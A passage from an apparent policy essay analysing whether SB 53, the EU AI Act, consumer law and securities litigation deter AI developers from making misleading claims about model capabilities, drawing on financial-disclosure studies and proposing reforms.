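On these numbers, SB 53's penalty wouldn't deter the developer even if getting caught were certain. At a 5% chance of being caught, a single penalty deters only claims worth less than $50,000, an amount the developer earns in about 80 seconds. The New York and Illinois laws change this little. If the developer made the claim three times and all three states counted the violations as harshly as possible, the penalties would total $17 million, with an expected cost of $850,000. SB 53's cap also doesn't grow with the company, whereas the EU's maximum rises with turnover.

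The EU fine is at least the right order of magnitude to change what a developer says. But $600 million is the maximum, and the Commission has never fined a model provider. If the developer expected a fine of a tenth of the maximum, the joint chance would have to be 83% for the fine to deter it.

The chance that a problem is discovered and the chance that the developer is then held liable also differ between cases. In Case A, anyone can see that the testing was limited, but a claimant could easily lose. In Case B, the developer would probably lose once the log was disclosed, but that may never happen. The expected cost depends on the product of the two chances, so it can be low in both cases.

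Lawsuits over company earnings announcements, the best-studied comparison, are rare. According to the Darden School of Business, researchers examined 158,000 quarterly announcements and found that 0.55% of those made on days when the whole market fell led to litigation. Most of those announcements were presumably honest, so the rate for misleading ones must be higher, but the figure is no reason to think that 5% is too low.

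The formula also overstates how much the law deters dishonesty, because it assumes that an honest developer faces no risk. The developer in Case C could be sued too. If honest developers had a 2% chance of losing and dishonest ones 5%, only the difference of three percentage points would discourage dishonesty.

### Penalties that are harder to predict

General consumer law could cost a developer far more than SB 53. At California's maximum of $2,500 per violation, a misleading announcement sent to a million customers could in theory bring a penalty of $2.5 billion. A judge would probably award much less, but the $302 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson shows that small penalties per violation can add up. The FTC, however, usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and Workado paid nothing.

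Investor claims vary even more. *Does litigation change managers' beliefs about the value of voluntarily disclosing bad news?* (Billings et al., 2021) covers 654 American shareholder suits over earnings disclosures, filed from 2001 to 2015. Judges dismissed or plaintiffs dropped 53% of them. Among the 301 that settled, the median settlement was $9.5 million, which M's developer earns in a little over four hours. The mean was $68.1 million because a few settlements were very large.

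Those figures probably understate what a leading AI company could owe. The median company in the sample was worth $970 million, while Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offering price. A 5% fall in its share price would reduce its market value by $55 billion. Only investors who bought during the relevant period could claim, and they would have to show that the misstatement caused their loss. But a small fraction of $55 billion would still exceed the EU fine.

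A court ruling in another company's case can also change how much a company owes. A jury's verdict against the media company Vivendi was worth an estimated $9 billion, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Expected Shareholder Litigation Affect Corporate ESG Reporting?* (2024). That amount fell by about $7 billion after the Supreme Court ruled in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) that investors who had bought shares on foreign exchanges couldn't sue under the main US securities-fraud provision.

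A small chance of a multibillion-dollar loss might lead a cautious board to test more carefully, but a less cautious board might ignore a risk that its lawyers can't quantify.

### Costs outside the formula

Being sued burdens a developer even if it wins. In the study by Billings et al., suits that ended in dismissal took nearly two years on average, and settled ones took nearly four. More than a quarter of the sued companies appointed a new chief executive within a year of the filing, though some would have done so anyway.

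A court order or recall could cost more than a fine. If M brought in half the developer's revenue and a regulator took it off the market for 30 days, the developer would lose about $820 million in sales. The threat of a recall encourages developers to make safer models more directly than it encourages them to make honest claims, because a recall doesn't depend on a misleading statement.

Executives may also have to pay personally. Companies buy insurance for their directors and officers, but Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) note in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* that this insurance doesn't cover dishonesty or intentional misconduct. An executive who approved M's system card knowing about the 57% run might not be covered, though one who approved the thin testing in Case A probably would be. Dunshee describes each public disclosure as a "high-severity risk for directors and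 officers". That risk may get an executive's attention more reliably than a fine the company pays.

Reputational damage could matter most. Anthropic gets about a fifth of its revenue from two customers. If M's developer had the same concentration and both customers left when the 57% run became public, it would lose $4 billion a year in revenue, whether or not a court ruled against it. The only probability that matters is therefore the chance of discovery. If that chance is 10%, the expected loss is $400 million in revenue, more than thirteen times the expected EU fine.

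This calculation depends on customers caring, which is doubtful for the same reasons that materiality is hard to prove under consumer law. If business customers do care, the law may influence developers more by making test logs public than by fining them.

### The case that liability makes claims more honest

Liability should make a reassuring claim more believable, because a developer without good evidence takes a bigger risk by making it. It should also help staff who want more testing. An engineer worried about the 57% run can take the problem to the company's lawyers, who have a reason to listen.

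Anthropic made a related argument in its letter supporting SB 53, as reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It warned that without the law, competitive pressure might lead developers to cut back on safety work and publish less about it. If someone enforces a common rule, a careful company can disclose a bad result without worrying that its rivals are hiding theirs.

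*Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) offers some theoretical support for the idea that penalties would change what developers say. In its mathematical model, increasing legal liability encourages companies to disclose voluntarily.

Company reports on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters also provide evidence. The *Morrison* ruling reduced the litigation risk of foreign companies that also listed shares in the United States. Lei, Shu and Thomas compared these companies with foreign companies that had no US listing and so were unaffected. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, after the ruling the US-listed companies used more optimistic language in their ESG reports and became less likely to publish a report or pay for outside assurance. The effects on tone and publication were stronger for companies from countries where it was harder for shareholders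 to sue.

This is encouraging, since system cards, like ESG reports, describe a company's effect on the outside world, and companies have had a lot of freedom over what goes into both. But optimistic language isn't necessarily false, and the study didn't test whether the reports became less accurate.

### Four other responses

A developer that fears being sued over an unjustified claim can run better tests and report them fully. It can also protect itself by hedging its wording, saying nothing, testing less or conceding that the model may have reached the threshold.

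| Response | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Consumer law | Securities law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Prohibited only if still misleading | The Commission can ask for exact results | A hedge in small print may not correct a confident headline | Mostly protects sincere opinions after a suitable inquiry |
| Silence | Large developers must summarise assessment results | Developers must answer the Commission's requests | Mostly allowed | Mostly allowed, except where SEC rules require disclosure |
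| Testing less | Allowed unless the framework promises more | Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation | Allowed, but leaves little basis for a claim | Harder to prove scienter, but risky under section 11 |
| Conceding | Allowed, but the framework may then require safeguards | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### Hedging

The law should encourage some hedging. "M scored 38% with these tools, and we don't know how much better tools would add" is more informative than "M is below our threshold". But developers may replace checkable claims with ones that nobody can check, such as "we take a rigorous approach to cyber risk". Consumer and securities law both tend to excuse statements that are too vague to rely on, so developers who make them are fairly safe from liability.

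Robinson, Skinner and Wang (2023), in *Litigation Risk and Environmental Disclosure Decisions*, found companies doing something similar. For each of seven lawsuits over environmental disclosures, they looked at how other companies in the defendant's narrow industry talked about the environment on investor conference calls in the two years before and the two years after the suit. The comparison group was companies in the same broad sector but a different narrow industry.

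After a competitor was sued, companies talked relatively more about the future and less about their record. They became more likely to announce emissions targets, which might not be due until 2050, and less likely to disclose past emissions, which outsiders can increasingly verify. The researchers found no evidence that the companies' emissions changed.

Seven lawsuits is a small number to generalise from, and this was a working paper. Still, an AI developer could likewise say less about M's test scores and more about the safeguards it plans for its next model. SB 53 makes it hard for large developers to switch completely, because they must publish their assessment results, but it does much less to stop them from publishing a thin summary alongside confident plans.

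### Silence

A developer can avoid making a misleading claim by making no claim. The public loses little if an executive stops giving vague assurances in interviews, but it loses a lot if the company stops publishing test scores. SB 53's duty to publish limits this response for large developers, but smaller ones can publish nothing.

Studies of financial disclosure disagree about whether lawsuits make companies quieter. Rogers and Van Buskirk's *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2008) examined 827 class actions over disclosure filed from 1996 to 2005. After being sued, companies were less likely to issue earnings forecasts or hold conference calls about earnings. The forecasts they did issue were shorter-term, included numbers less often and gave wider ranges. These forecasts were about as accurate as before, which suggests that the companies could still make good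 forecasts but preferred not to.

But being sued is different from knowing a suit is possible, and companies that get sued may be in unusual trouble. Other researchers have therefore studied changes in the law that affected many companies at once.

A ruling by the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states reduced companies' liability, and they disclosed less as a result. The ruling required investors to allege "deliberate" recklessness, which made class actions harder to bring. The American Accounting Association reports that the number of suits then fell by 50% more in that court's territory than elsewhere, and that companies there became about 6% less likely to issue at least one earnings forecast a year. Three years later, they were issuing an average of 2.5 forecasts a year, compared with 3.5 in the rest of the country, according to CFO Dive.

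Bourveau and colleagues found the opposite for derivative suits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states began requiring shareholders to ask the board's permission before every such suit, and boards usually refuse. The researchers compared companies affected by the later law changes with other companies. Their measure of how often companies issued earnings forecasts rose by about 12%, management's discussion in annual reports became about 7% longer, and voluntary filings rose by about 8%. The increase was concentrated in industries with unpredictable sales or profits, where an honest forecast can easily turn out wrong, and frontier AI is at least as unpredictable as those industries.

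Boone, Fich and Griffin (2023), in *Shareholder litigation risk and the information environment*, offer an explanation for the conflict. Securities class actions concern what a company said, while derivative suits can concern almost any wrongdoing by managers. Weakening derivative suits may therefore change how companies operate, and through that their disclosure. The paper also found that when derivative suits became harder to bring, companies disclosed more often but the gap in knowledge between market participants grew, so the extra disclosure evidently didn't leave investors better informed.

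An investor suing over M's system card would be challenging a statement, so the class-action studies are the closer comparison. They suggest that the threat of a suit tends to increase disclosure, but that a company may become more guarded after being sued.

### Testing less

If the engineers in Case B hadn't run a better test, the developer would have had no 57% result to leave out, and Case B would have become Case A, which is harder for most claimants to win. A cynical lawyer might therefore advise against strong elicitation or against keeping records of informal runs.

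Under SB 53, a developer worried about liability can promise less testing in its framework. The EU's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluation is the best protection against this.

Developers also have commercial reasons to test some abilities. M's engineers need to know how well it writes and repairs software, and these skills overlap with hacking. Biology tests would be easier to cut, because no paying customer needs to know whether M can help make a pathogen.

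None of the disclosure studies measures this problem directly. The ESG study is mildly reassuring. It found that companies bought less outside assurance when litigation risk fell, which suggests that fear of lawsuits had encouraged them to check their reports. But checking a report that a company already plans to publish is different from searching for a result that might delay a launch.

### Conceding the threshold

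A developer can also stop claiming that a model lacks a capability and treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did this in February 2026 when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity, and in August it said it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next frontier model.

These statements show that developers are willing to concede that a model may have reached a threshold without conclusive evidence, but not that the law made them do so. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model needed them, and that July OpenAI took a similar precaution against biological risks with its ChatGPT agent. Both releases came before California enacted SB 53. Better models, the companies' own policies and worried employees could all explain the change.

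The financial literature suggests that liability could encourage such concessions. Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, questioned how Rogers and Van Buskirk interpreted their results. Billings et al. later separated good news from bad, comparing sued companies' forecasts in the eight quarters before and after each suit. Forecasts that lowered expectations rose 28%, from 0.495 to 0.635 per quarter, while those that raised expectations fell by about a fifth, from 0.448 to 0.356. A comparison with similar companies that hadn't been sued supported the same conclusion. Managers had apparently learned to warn investors early and to be careful about promising good results.

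A regulator would be reassured to hear that a model is below a capability threshold and concerned to hear that the developer can't rule out that the model has reached it. A developer that followed the same pattern would concede more often that its model may have reached a threshold, and would make fewer reassuring claims. The comparison works less well for investors, who may see a powerful model as good news.

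A concession is usually good for safety if the developer then applies the stronger safeguards. But if developers said "we can't rule it out" about every model, readers couldn't tell a borderline model from one that had easily passed the threshold. A developer that already had proof of the dangerous capability could also use the phrase to conceal it.

Admitting that a model has reached a capability threshold can also increase legal exposure. OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex led to the accusation that the company had released the model without safeguards its framework required. Under SB 53, a developer whose safeguards aren't ready therefore has a reason to keep claiming that its model is below the threshold.

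### How far the comparison goes

Anyone can check a quarterly earnings forecast against the actual figure within months. M's true ability may never become clear, so a developer that claims M is unable to do something has less reason to fear being proved wrong. The financial studies also cover hundreds or thousands of companies, while only a few develop frontier models, and one stubborn chief executive could matter more than the average response across companies. Most of the studies measure how much companies said, or how optimistic they sounded, rather than whether they told the truth.

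Companies do respond to litigation risk, but often by changing which statements they make. The evidence on the direction of that response is probably more useful than the percentages.

### Possible reforms

The simplest reform is a higher cap. The $10 million maximum in an earlier version of SB 53 would have raised the expected cost of one violation from $50,000 to only $500,000. With a 5% chance of being penalized, offsetting a $50 million gain would take a penalty of $1 billion, or 5% of the developer's annual revenue. Business groups told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that enforcement should focus on material failures and exclude technical paperwork errors. That concern is reasonable, though SB 53 already ties the amount to severity. A bigger problem is that a $1 billion penalty would give developers more reason to test less. Legislators could reduce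 that incentive by reserving the highest penalties for developers that knowingly hide a result, as in Case B.

Better detection could deter misleading statements equally well with smaller fines. If audits raised the joint chance to 50%, a $100 million penalty would match the gain. But audits cost money, and superficial ones would catch little.

Legislators could also state what evidence a developer needs before it claims that a model is below a threshold. They could require the developer to test with tools at least as strong as those its customers get, keep a record of every run on the relevant tests, and say in advance what result would change its conclusion. This would help most in Case A, where the current argument is about what counts as reasonable.

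The usual objection is that testing methods change faster than statutes. In its letter, Anthropic praised SB 53 for using disclosure requirements instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", meaning SB 1047. A rule would keep up with the products if it referred to customers' own tools instead of naming particular tests, which would quickly become outdated. But a developer that met this minimum might treat it as all the law required.

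A different reform would reduce or waive penalties for a developer that promptly publishes an unfavourable result, even if the result shows that an earlier claim was wrong. In Case C, the developer could then publish the outsiders' 61% result without making it easy for claimants to win.

Companies may use legal protection mainly to say more flattering things. In 2005, regulators required American companies to disclose risk factors, and such warnings can help protect forecasts from lawsuits. A study described by HKUST (2022) found that companies made more forward-looking statements afterwards, but these were mostly optimistic, and the number of pessimistic ones changed little. A safe harbour for AI developers should therefore cover the disclosure of bad results, not every claim that comes with a warning.

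Business groups asked California to give developers 60 days to correct violations, which would be a poor way to provide this protection. The developer in Case B could hide the 57% run, launch M, and publish the result only after the Attorney General had found it. With revenue of $20 billion a year, it takes in about $3.3 billion in 60 days. A fairer version would protect only developers that come forward before anyone starts investigating, although a developer confident that nobody would find the log would still have little reason to come forward.
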